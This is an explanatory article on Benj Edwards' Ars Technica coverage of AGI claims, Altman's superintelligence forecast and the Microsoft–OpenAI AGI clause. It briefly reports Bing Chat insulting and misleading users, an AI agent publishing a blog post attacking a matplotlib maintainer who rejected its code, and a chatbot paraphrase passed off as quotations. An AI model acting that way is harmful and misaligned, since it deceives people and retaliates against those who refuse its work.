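# Benj Edwards' reporting on AGI and superintelligence claims by AI lab leaders

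## Benj Edwards and his AI reporting at Ars Technica

Benj Edwards is a technology journalist and computing historian who covered artificial intelligence for Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, from August 2022 until early 2026. In that time the heads of the leading AI companies made public claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, neither of which has a settled test, and Edwards wrote about several of them. Three examples show how hard such claims are to assess. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast in September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to a level of profit. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored unusually high on ARC-AGI, a series of tests made of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy.

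Edwards wrote about computer history before he covered AI. In 2005 he founded the blog Vintage Computing and Gaming, declaring that people were living through "the most important and exciting transition in human history" as computers entered their lives. He repeated the line two decades later in *Vintage Computing and Gaming is 20* (Edwards, 2025), adding that there was a lot more to say about the transition. In between, he wrote for publications including The Atlantic, Fast Company, PCWorld and Macworld. In a May 2023 blog post, he described himself as Ars Technica's AI and Machine Learning Reporter and counted 23 pieces on old technology that he had written alongside his AI coverage since the previous August. By November 2024, Ars Technica listed him as Senior AI Reporter.

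Edwards describes the job on his website as "originating the beat". In a longer biography there, he claims the first news stories on prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them against its user's or developer's wishes) and on private medical photographs in AI training data. He also claims to have popularised "confabulation" as a term for what most people call hallucination, when a language model fills a gap with a plausible invention. A journalist's own biography is weak evidence of who was first. His early work on confabulation is easier to confirm, because the programmer Simon Willison, whose blog has a running file of posts on Edwards, helped review his long April 2023 article on why ChatGPT and Bing Chat make things up.

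### What AGI and superintelligence mean

AGI means, roughly, AI with broad human-level ability. OpenAI's charter defines it more specifically as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Some descriptions also include the consequences of that ability. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport summarises the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry as being about systems so much smarter than people that nobody could contain or control them. Under that description, a system that was vastly smarter than everyone but perfectly obedient might not count as superintelligence.

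Suppose a company announces that its newest model is AGI in the charter's sense. The model writes software and drafts contracts better than most people who do either job, but it cannot mend a pipe or lift a patient out of bed. If "work" covers only what people do at a computer, the announcement may well be true. If it covers all paid work, counted by the hours people spend on it, the announcement could easily be false, and counting by wages might change the answer again. Two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and no further experiment on the model would settle the matter. The claim can be tested only once somebody specifies the tasks, the standard of performance and the way of counting.

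A forecast inherits the same trouble. If nobody has said what would count as superintelligence, nobody can say afterwards whether it arrived on time.

Journalists have disagreed about how to treat such claims. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, writers including Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman have urged colleagues and the public to take AGI seriously. Newton warns that sceptics play down AI's capabilities at their own risk. The critic Max Read, interviewed in the same piece, connects that mood to a cycle of hype and doubt going back to ChatGPT's release in 2022, and wants journalists to be precise about what they mean. The two positions are compatible, since a journalist can take AGI seriously and still ask what a chief executive means by the term.

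### Four articles on the claims

Four of Edwards' articles at Ars Technica are directly relevant to the subject. The descriptions here and in later sections are based on headlines, dates and independent pages, not on the articles' text.

- September 2024: Altman's forecast, with the phrase "few thousand days" in the headline.
- December 2024: OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its smaller sibling o3-mini. The headline's label for them is "simulated reasoning" models, that is, models that write out intermediate steps before answering.
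- June 2025: the launch of o3-pro, and what AI "reasoning" does, with the word in quotation marks.
- July 2025: "What is AGI? Nobody agrees".

The scepticism in these headlines is mostly about words. The phrase "simulated reasoning" implies that the models do something new but avoids calling it simply reasoning, and the quotation marks in the June 2025 headline have the same effect. The quotation marks in the Altman headline are much weaker evidence of scepticism, since any reporter would put them around somebody else's forecast. The July 2025 headline goes furthest, because if nobody agrees on what AGI is, a bare claim to have built it is like the imaginary company's announcement above.

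None of the four headlines, however, states that AGI is far off or that Altman was wrong. A reporter who expected superintelligence within five years could have published under all four. Editors at many news sites also write or rewrite headlines, so even the doubt about vocabulary may have come partly from Ars Technica's editors.

### What Edwards has said elsewhere

Willison's file holds 17 posts from 2023 to 2025, several of which quote Edwards directly. The earliest quotation, and the angriest, is from February 2023, days after Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant and users found it insulting and misleading them. Edwards called it "deeply unethical" to lend a "superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company, and manipulative to let people think the program had feelings. Two months later he explained how language models come to make false statements. When the language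 model GPT-3 is given the words "Mary had a", he wrote, it will usually continue with "little lamb", because that sequence probably occurs thousands of times in its training data. If the sentence begins by mentioning a hospital, the likely continuation becomes a baby or a series of tests. The model supplies what is probable given the context, which is often but not always true.

He also doubted claims from outside the companies. In July 2023, when a study found that ChatGPT was getting worse, the headline on his report noted that some experts were unconvinced.

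Edwards came closest to discussing AGI tests in July 2024, when he wrote that the benchmark scores companies use to advertise new models "aren't necessarily scientifically sound" and don't capture what using a model is like. He preferred Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. He called this "vibemarking". His preference is reasonable for choosing a chatbot, but the votes would be little help in judging a claim of AGI. They record which answer people liked better and rank the models against one another, whereas a claim of AGI is about how a model compares with human beings at their work.

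In the same month he wrote that language models could carry ideas between academic fields, and he said this meant humans would make the breakthroughs, with the models as translators. This is the closest he comes in these quotations to setting a limit on what the models can do, and it concerns the models of mid-2024. By August 2025 he was describing them as "intelligence without agency", a voice with no person behind it. That description is compatible with AGI being near, because he grants the models intelligence and denies them a self, and a system could in principle do most of the world's paid work without having a self. The description would count against AGI only if "agency" included the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires, but the passage is about voices and persons.

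Willison is not a neutral collector, since Edwards regularly quoted him, the two appeared together at an Ars Technica event in November 2024, and Willison posted what struck him as worth keeping. Other open sources suggest the same picture, though. In Looks Like New's December 2023 podcast episode, *What is the new language of AI?*, Edwards discusses how to find new language for developments in AI, which fits both "confabulation" and "simulated reasoning". In a January 2025 essay on his blog, Edwards attacked surveillance, predatory app stores and copy-protection law, while calling himself a "huge fan of technology". He was complaining about how companies treat their customers, which is a separate matter from whether their machines work.

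Edwards has also worked with AI himself. *Apple II Agent* (Edwards, 2026) describes a project that lets Anthropic's model Claude Opus write programs for an Apple IIe, a 1980s home computer. The user types a request on the Apple, the model writes the program and tests it in an emulator on a modern computer, and the finished code goes over a network cable directly into the Apple's memory.

Edwards does not say in any of these remarks whether or when AGI might come, or what test he would accept, so they are not grounds for attributing a position on AGI timelines to him. They do support calling him sceptical of loose language, benchmarks and chatbots presented as persons.

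### The retraction and dismissal of February 2026

Edwards' job ended over an article on another subject. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, had rejected a code contribution from an account that he identified as an AI agent. A blog post then appeared under the agent's name accusing him of "gatekeeping". On Friday 13 February 2026, Ars Technica ran a story about this under the bylines of Edwards and Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor. The story attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica had not contacted him and that the quotations "never existed".

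404 Media first reported the retraction in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which found that the site had taken the story down later the same Friday. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also dates the retraction to that Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) puts it two days later. In an editor's note dated Sunday 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher said that an AI tool had generated the quotations, called their publication a "serious failure of our standards", and apologised to Shambaugh. The site's rules allowed AI-generated material only as a labelled demonstration.

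Edwards took full responsibility that day in a statement on Bluesky, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces at length. By his account, he was ill and hurrying to add material from Shambaugh's new blog post to the previous day's draft. He tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, meant to extract exact quotations from a source and list them for his outline. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and at some point in that exchange he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes as a quotation. He did not check the notes against the blog before using them. He said that Orland had "no role in this error" and that the two of them had written the article's text themselves.

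Shambaugh had instead guessed that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and made up something plausible. Edwards' account is first-hand and more detailed, but he was the one at fault, and nobody has published the ChatGPT exchange. In either case, a single check against the short blog post would have caught the error. Edwards already knew not to fill gaps with guesses. In a 2017 post about one of his early magazine features, he admitted to filling gaps in the story with whatever made the most sense, called this a "terrible practice" among journalists, and said he now ran far over budget on research so as never to assume anything.

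On 27 February Aurich Lawson, Ars Technica's creative director, told readers that the site had completed its review and taken "the appropriate internal steps". He promised a public guide to the newsroom's use of AI and declined to discuss personnel. By the next day Edwards' staff biography was in the past tense. Dupré broke the news of Edwards' dismissal for the magazine Futurism in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, and Roush (2026) relayed it on 3 March in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*. Neither Ars Technica nor Condé Nast answered Dupré's questions, and Edwards said he could not comment.

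It is unclear how far back this reaches into the coverage of AGI. Fisher wrote that the site had reviewed "recent work", had found no further problems, and regarded the case "at this time" as isolated. This is evidence in Edwards' favour, but the publisher was reviewing itself. Fisher wrote the note two days after the article and did not specify which pieces the editors had examined, how they had done so, or how far back "recent" went. The July 2025 article on the meaning of AGI was then seven months old, and the one on Altman's forecast was nearly seventeen months old. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* criticised Fisher for not explaining how the quotations got past the editors or what would change, and asked whether Edwards had used the tool before. Lawson's closing statement did not answer that question.

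Edwards admitted to not checking one set of quotations in one article. That is a fair reason to verify any quotation that rests on his word alone, but it is weak evidence that his earlier articles have the same fault. None of the reports on his dismissal mentions a second article with invented quotations. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, so he cannot have used the experimental tool for the two 2024 articles, though ChatGPT was available throughout. Readers can also check the claims he reported without relying on him, because Altman published his forecast in his own essay, other reporters described the Microsoft contract, and the o3 scores are public.

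## Sam Altman's forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days"

Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on his personal blog on 23 September 2024, is mostly about prosperity. He expects AI to bring personal assistants, tailored schooling and better health care, and eventually a team of virtual experts for everyone. He makes the forecast in one sentence: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". In the same sentence, he says it may take longer but that he is confident "we'll get there".

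### The argument of the essay

Altman supports his forecast only with past developments. He wrote that deep learning worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", and that people put increasing resources into it.

In deep learning, a program trains a large neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *The Intelligence Age* quote Altman describing deep learning as an algorithm that can "really, truly learn any distribution of data", or the rules that produce the data. The rules matter because a network that had learned only what chess games look like could write out plausible games, while one that had learned the rules behind good play could win them. If the same holds for writing, a large enough network trained on what people have written should pick up some of the reasoning that went into it.

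"Predictably" refers to a regularity that researchers at OpenAI described in 2020. As the computing power used in training grows, a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With b at about 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the remaining error by about 11 per cent. Resources come into the argument because each further 11 per cent reduction takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, so progress from scale alone depends on somebody continuing to pay for it.

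The last step, from these three facts to superintelligence, is the weakest. Lockwood takes the essay to imply that such scaling laws can predict when a model will meet some definition of AGI, but they only relate error to computing power. Predicting a date also requires knowing how fast computing power will grow and what level of error amounts to superintelligence. People can at least estimate the growth, but nobody knows the error level, and Altman does not propose a figure or even define superintelligence. VentureBeat had to borrow a definition, AI "vastly smarter than humans", from OpenAI's earlier statements.

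The argument supports the claim that the models would probably keep improving for as long as the money lasted. That was worth saying in 2024, when it was open to dispute, but it would have supported "a few hundred days" or "twenty thousand days" about as well as "a few thousand days".

### When the days run out

"A few" is not a number. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, called the range open-ended, since 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen. Counting from the day Altman published the essay gives these dates:

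| Days | Date reached | Years from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | March 2030 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | December 2032 | 8.2 |
| 4,000 | September 2035 | 11.0 |
| 5,000 | June 2038 | 13.7 |

By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed, 40 per cent of the way to the first date and 16 per cent of the way to the last. The forecast departed less from OpenAI's earlier position than its exclamation mark implies. In May 2023 the company had said that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, a period ending in May 2033, a few months after day 3,000.

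Taken literally, Altman's sentence could not be proven wrong by any particular date. He called superintelligence in a few thousand days "possible" and said it might take longer, and both statements could still be true if it has not arrived by June 2038. Only his confidence that it will eventually arrive could turn out to be misplaced.

It is fairer to read Altman as thinking that superintelligence would more likely than not arrive within 5,000 days. On that reading, his forecast is wrong if superintelligence has not arrived by June 2038, or by December 2032 if "a few" is taken to mean three. It would also be wrong, by being too cautious, if superintelligence arrived before day 1,000 (20 June 2027).

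Altman's forecast would have been easier to score if he had given a percentage. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who gave superintelligence a 70 per cent chance by day 3,000 would score 0.09 if it came and 0.49 if it did not. "It is possible" fits a 5 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance equally well, so it can't be scored this way. Even with a percentage, somebody would have to decide whether superintelligence had arrived.

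### How other outlets presented it

The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"* led with the economics and reported the hedge. VentureBeat quoted the forecast and the hedge together, but then calculated that a thousand days is about 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years most experts give. Altman had written "a few thousand", and even two thousand days is longer than five years. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence 'in a few thousand days'* had the most excited tone. Under the line "Superintelligence is coming", it described Altman as declaring that humanity was on the brink of a revolution.

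Edwards' headline at Ars Technica put the number in quotation marks, as did those at Fortune and TechRadar, so on that evidence his treatment was ordinary. Readers who saw only one of these headlines would not learn that Altman had left the word "superintelligence" undefined.

OpenAI was raising money when Altman published the essay. Nine days later, on 2 October 2024, the company announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. When Altman made similar claims the following January, Futurism pointed out that they neatly fitted his business proposition, which was that OpenAI could build economically compelling AI if it had more money and computing power. The same is true of the 2024 essay, where Altman wants computing power to become cheap and the whole argument rests on scale. This is a good reason to give less weight to his word, but it does not affect the scaling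 curves, which other people have measured. A chief executive who sincerely believed the forecast would also have sought the same money.

### Altman's later statements

Over the next two years Altman's dates mostly moved closer, while he grew impatient with the terminology. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts that claim with his later remarks. That same month he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. He preferred OpenAI's own five-level scale, but admitted that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that two weeks later he was trying to calm a rumour that the company had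 already achieved AGI in secret.

According to AI Magazine (2025), Altman said at a 2025 conference held by the data company Snowflake that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and the same person's definition often changes. He added that whether people declare "superintelligence victory in 2028, 2030 or 2032" matters much less than the smooth exponential of progress. Those years fall between about 1,200 and just over 3,000 days after his original forecast, so he was now talking about the near end of his original range and somewhat before it. The word "declare" also suggests that the date depends partly on who is declaring it, since people looking at the same curve could choose any of the three years.

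Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June. "The takeoff has started", he wrote, and humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence", though "close" is vaguer than "a few thousand days". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but attacked the essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* for reassuring readers when, in his view, things go badly by default.

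In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Edwards had made a similar point the month before in an article headlined "What is AGI? Nobody agrees". Chelsea_Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*, also reported Altman's forecast that AI would make breakthroughs in areas such as mathematics and scientific discovery within two years. This forecast is more useful because it specifies a subject and a deadline, and the mathematical part came true in little over a year.

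He gave the German newspaper Die Welt another date that September, saying he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things "that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). This is closer to a testable claim than anything in the 2024 essay, but it is easy to meet, because even a pocket calculator does things people cannot do. At some point he also suggested that by the end of 2028, only 1,560 days after the essay, more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. But there is no unit for intellectual capacity, and a vast number of mediocre systems might fit the description without any of them being superintelligent.

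By July 2026 Altman was saying that the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction, had already begun. Fortune (2026) reported that one expert disagreed, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, had expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Altman also said he had started thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

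On 26 August 2026, TIME published interviews with OpenAI's leaders in Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarised Altman's estimate there: OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. The wording is Latent Space's, and it implies that OpenAI would choose the test, apply it to a system that outsiders may not be able to use, and announce the result. Eight days after the interviews appeared, OpenAI used the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to market its new GPT-6 Astra model, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Thirteen months earlier, Altman had said that he did not find the term AGI very useful.

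AGI went from something OpenAI knew how to build, to a question that didn't matter, to something the company expected to announce, and Altman never committed to a test that somebody else could run. A person can reasonably think a word is sloppy and still use it because everyone else does, and none of this makes the 2024 forecast wrong.

### The case against dismissing it as hype

The recent record of AI forecasting counts against dismissing Altman's forecast as salesmanship. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months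 generally happened in six to 18.

Some forecasts missed by a lot. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most, estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

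Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in the result. But he also reports his own errors, most of which were on the cautious side. Anyone who dismissed Altman's forecast in 2024 because AI companies always exaggerate was relying on a generalisation that did badly over the period Todd examined.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is weak evidence on the other side. By August 2026 this anonymous site had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and these were chosen for their prominence. The Ledger also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly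 optimistic, so the two tallies disagree less than they seem to. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, and the Ledger graded this possibility as a prediction.

Todd's rule of thumb is that events take between one and three times as long as company leaders say. Taking Altman's "few thousand days" as 3,000, the rule would give a range of 3,000 to 9,000 days, putting the arrival of superintelligence between December 2032 and 2049. However, 18 months of data do not show that the rule holds over such a long period. Superintelligence could arrive before this range if AI speeds up its own development, or after it if the money for ever larger computers runs out.

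The more serious difficulty is that Todd was scoring forecasts with defined endpoints. FrontierMath has a fixed set of problems, and a company either has $90 billion in revenue or hasn't. His findings are good evidence for the middle of Altman's argument, that the models would keep improving, but they don't supply the missing threshold for superintelligence. The last two years look very fast if superintelligence means solving problems that defeated the best human minds, but much less has happened if it means a transformed economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

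People already disagree in this way about the systems of 2026. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He still finds a creative spark missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models, and that many people who say "AGI" today really mean superintelligence. He separates how general a system is from how capable it is, so a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but barely articulate. On his view, superintelligence would have to score high on both scales, and someone would have to decide how high. If Altman announces superintelligence in December 2032, Goertzel and Agüera y Arcas may well disagree about whether he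 is right.

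## How the Microsoft–OpenAI contract defined AGI

Altman could leave superintelligence undefined in an essay, but OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft required someone to decide whether AGI had arrived. From 2019, the partnership included what people came to call the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI. The companies revised the arrangement several times before apparently abandoning it in April 2026. They announced only summaries of the terms, and outsiders know the rest from court filings and press reports.

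### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would cover some of the cost by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not include AGI itself. Fortune (2019) quoted OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that the company licensed technology to pay for building AGI, and had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had a mission to make AGI benefit everyone, and giving one corporation the rights to AGI would have been hard to reconcile with that.

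The nonprofit's board could trigger the clause. In November 2023, CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted a page on OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." The page repeated the charter's definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, and excluded any system that met it from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The current version of the page, *Our structure*, no longer has this passage.

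OpenAI had not always used the charter's definition of AGI. In the 2019 announcement about Microsoft, Brockman described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A model that did the ordinary work of most offices competently but without special brilliance might meet only the charter's definition, and a brilliant scientific model that needed constant supervision might meet only Brockman's.

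According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft then built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. It had access to the technology through 2030, unless OpenAI's board determined before then that OpenAI had achieved AGI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, says Microsoft would in that case have lost access to future models. Microsoft could presumably have kept using the models it already had while OpenAI and Microsoft's competitors moved ahead.

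Microsoft had the most to lose from a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI. It had no seat on the board that would make that finding, but it had some influence over who did. After the directors fired Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, exchanged text messages with Altman about who should replace the directors. According to GeekWire's account of the messages, both men objected to some of the candidates.

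Musk (2024) made this complaint in court three months later. In *Complaint*, he alleged that Altman had picked the new directors with Microsoft's approval, and that they lacked the expertise to judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He also alleged that OpenAI had already reached it. GPT-4, its best model at the time, had scored in the 90th percentile on a bar exam, and Microsoft's own researchers had called it an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. His argument about the board is stronger than his argument about GPT-4, because passing a bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's job, let alone most jobs, and the word "incomplete" weakens his claim.

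No court settled the matter. Musk's later federal case ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Just before the closing arguments, The Information observed that AGI had been present throughout the trial but had not been discussed directly. The judge had told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case".

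### The profit test of 2023

In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) reproduces the report's central passage. Under the undisclosed agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

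This quickly became "AGI means $100 billion in profits". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* said the two firms had defined AGI as OpenAI generating at least that much profit. The writer could not open the original report, but assumed the figure was annual and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever".

The shorthand is wrong because the $100 billion was a total, not a yearly figure. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so an annual profit of $100 billion would have been about five times that year's revenue. But a business making $10 billion a year in profit would reach the total in ten years.

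The test also required only that a system be able to generate the $100 billion, even if OpenAI had not yet earned it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, and Microsoft's access ran only through 2030. If OpenAI had needed to earn the money first, it would have had about two years to do so, and the clause could hardly ever have taken effect. A system able to generate the money could have met the test much sooner.

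The word "only" makes the profit test a requirement for AGI, but meeting it may not be enough. The Decoder describes the test as an addition to wording much like the charter's, about outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. Suppose that OpenAI attached advertisements to a mediocre chatbot, a billion people used it every day, and the profits eventually passed $100 billion. The chatbot would count as AGI if profit alone defined it, but not if it also had to outperform humans.

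If that description is correct, OpenAI's website gave an incomplete account in November 2023. It mentioned the board and the charter's definition but not profits, which an agreement from the same year reportedly made a condition.

The reported $100 billion figure probably came from the way OpenAI paid its investors. Since 2019 it had capped their returns, with the surplus meant for the nonprofit. The first backers could make up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, remarked in an email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. That target is close to $100 billion, though Bloomberg Law does not connect it with AGI.

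On this reading, the test protected the investors, because OpenAI's board could not declare AGI and walk away until the company had a system that could earn enough to pay them everything they could claim. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The profit test would have ensured that OpenAI could at least pay that return.

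Reports differ on how much the clause could still limit Microsoft's access after 2023. The Decoder cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The Information and GeekWire describe a board that could cut off access before then. Microsoft fought hard over the clause in 2025, which fits The Information and GeekWire's account better.

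### A capable system that loses money

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work better than people do, with little supervision. Customers pay $50 billion a year to use it, but running it costs $55 billion, so OpenAI loses $5 billion a year.

Under the charter's wording, this system is AGI if everyone accepts some way of counting "most" work. The work has to be economically valuable to somebody, but it does not have to earn OpenAI a profit. Before the 2023 agreement, the board could have declared AGI and ended Microsoft's access to later models.

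The profit test gives no clear answer. Microsoft would point to the losses. OpenAI could reply that computing gets cheaper, and that if running costs fell by half, to $27.5 billion, the system would make a profit of $22.5 billion a year and reach $100 billion in about four and a half years. Microsoft could answer that rivals would cut their prices too. If prices also fell by half, revenue would drop to $25 billion and the system would still lose money. Even if the two companies agreed about what the system can do, they could disagree about whether it is AGI because they expected different chip costs and competition.

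Under the arrangement that replaced this one in October 2025, OpenAI would declare AGI and a panel of independent experts would then check the declaration. The companies did not announce which definition the experts had to apply. If it was the charter's wording alone, they would probably confirm the unprofitable system as AGI. If the financial condition still applied, they would have to forecast the price of computing.

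### Money as a measure of intelligence

Thurrott's article called the profit test "patently ludicrous". It argued that AGI is a technical term, that people can prove or disprove whether a system qualifies by using it, and that Microsoft and OpenAI could have tied their partnership to profits without pretending that this had anything to do with AGI. The article is right about the language. Profit is a poor measure of a system's intelligence because it also depends on prices, rivals and costs.

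One can reply that a contract serves a different purpose from a scientific definition. Willison points out that companies signing an agreement that depends on AGI need something "a little more concrete" than the charter's sentence. If two firms disagree about whether a machine outperforms humans at most valuable work, a judge has little basis for deciding, but accountants can add up profits. Thurrott in effect partly concedes this when he suggests tying the deal openly to profits, since he objects mainly to the AGI label.

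However, the reply works best for a test based on profits already earned, which accountants can audit, and the companies apparently did not choose that test. The reported wording refers to an ability to generate profits, which is a forecast, and sets no time limit. A system that made $5 billion a year would generate $100 billion in 20 years if it kept its customers. The companies gave up some of the meaning of AGI to get a number, but they could still disagree about whether a system was able to reach it. The definition still helped Microsoft, because OpenAI would have needed a credible financial case as well as a technical one before cutting off its largest investor.

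### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company. It needed consent from Microsoft, whose investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. The AGI clause gave OpenAI leverage of its own. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, the negotiations were acrimonious, and Microsoft fought to stop OpenAI from limiting Microsoft's access to future technology after AGI.

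On a podcast in February 2025, Nadella had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, reported the remark under a headline claiming that Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI. That goes further than Nadella did, since he was objecting to companies judging their own progress. His objection was sound, but it also served Microsoft's interests, because Microsoft could have lost access to new models if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI.

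Edwards' headline "What is AGI? Nobody agrees" appeared that July, seven months after the report of the profit test and three months before the companies announced the panel. The headline was timely, although the two companies had apparently agreed on some wording for a definition in 2023. Much of their dispute was about what should happen to Microsoft once OpenAI met that definition.

### The expert panel

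The companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could block a premature claim, but it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI.

A declaration of AGI also mattered less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft could still lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end after 2030 anyway. The revenue share alone gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Thurrott put the share at 20 per cent, which would be $4 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion.

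The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not disclosing a definition, criteria or the names of the panel members. It also called it odd that they made so much depend on a term both chief executives had disparaged. OpenAI had written that March that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", but the contract treated AGI as something either reached or not reached.

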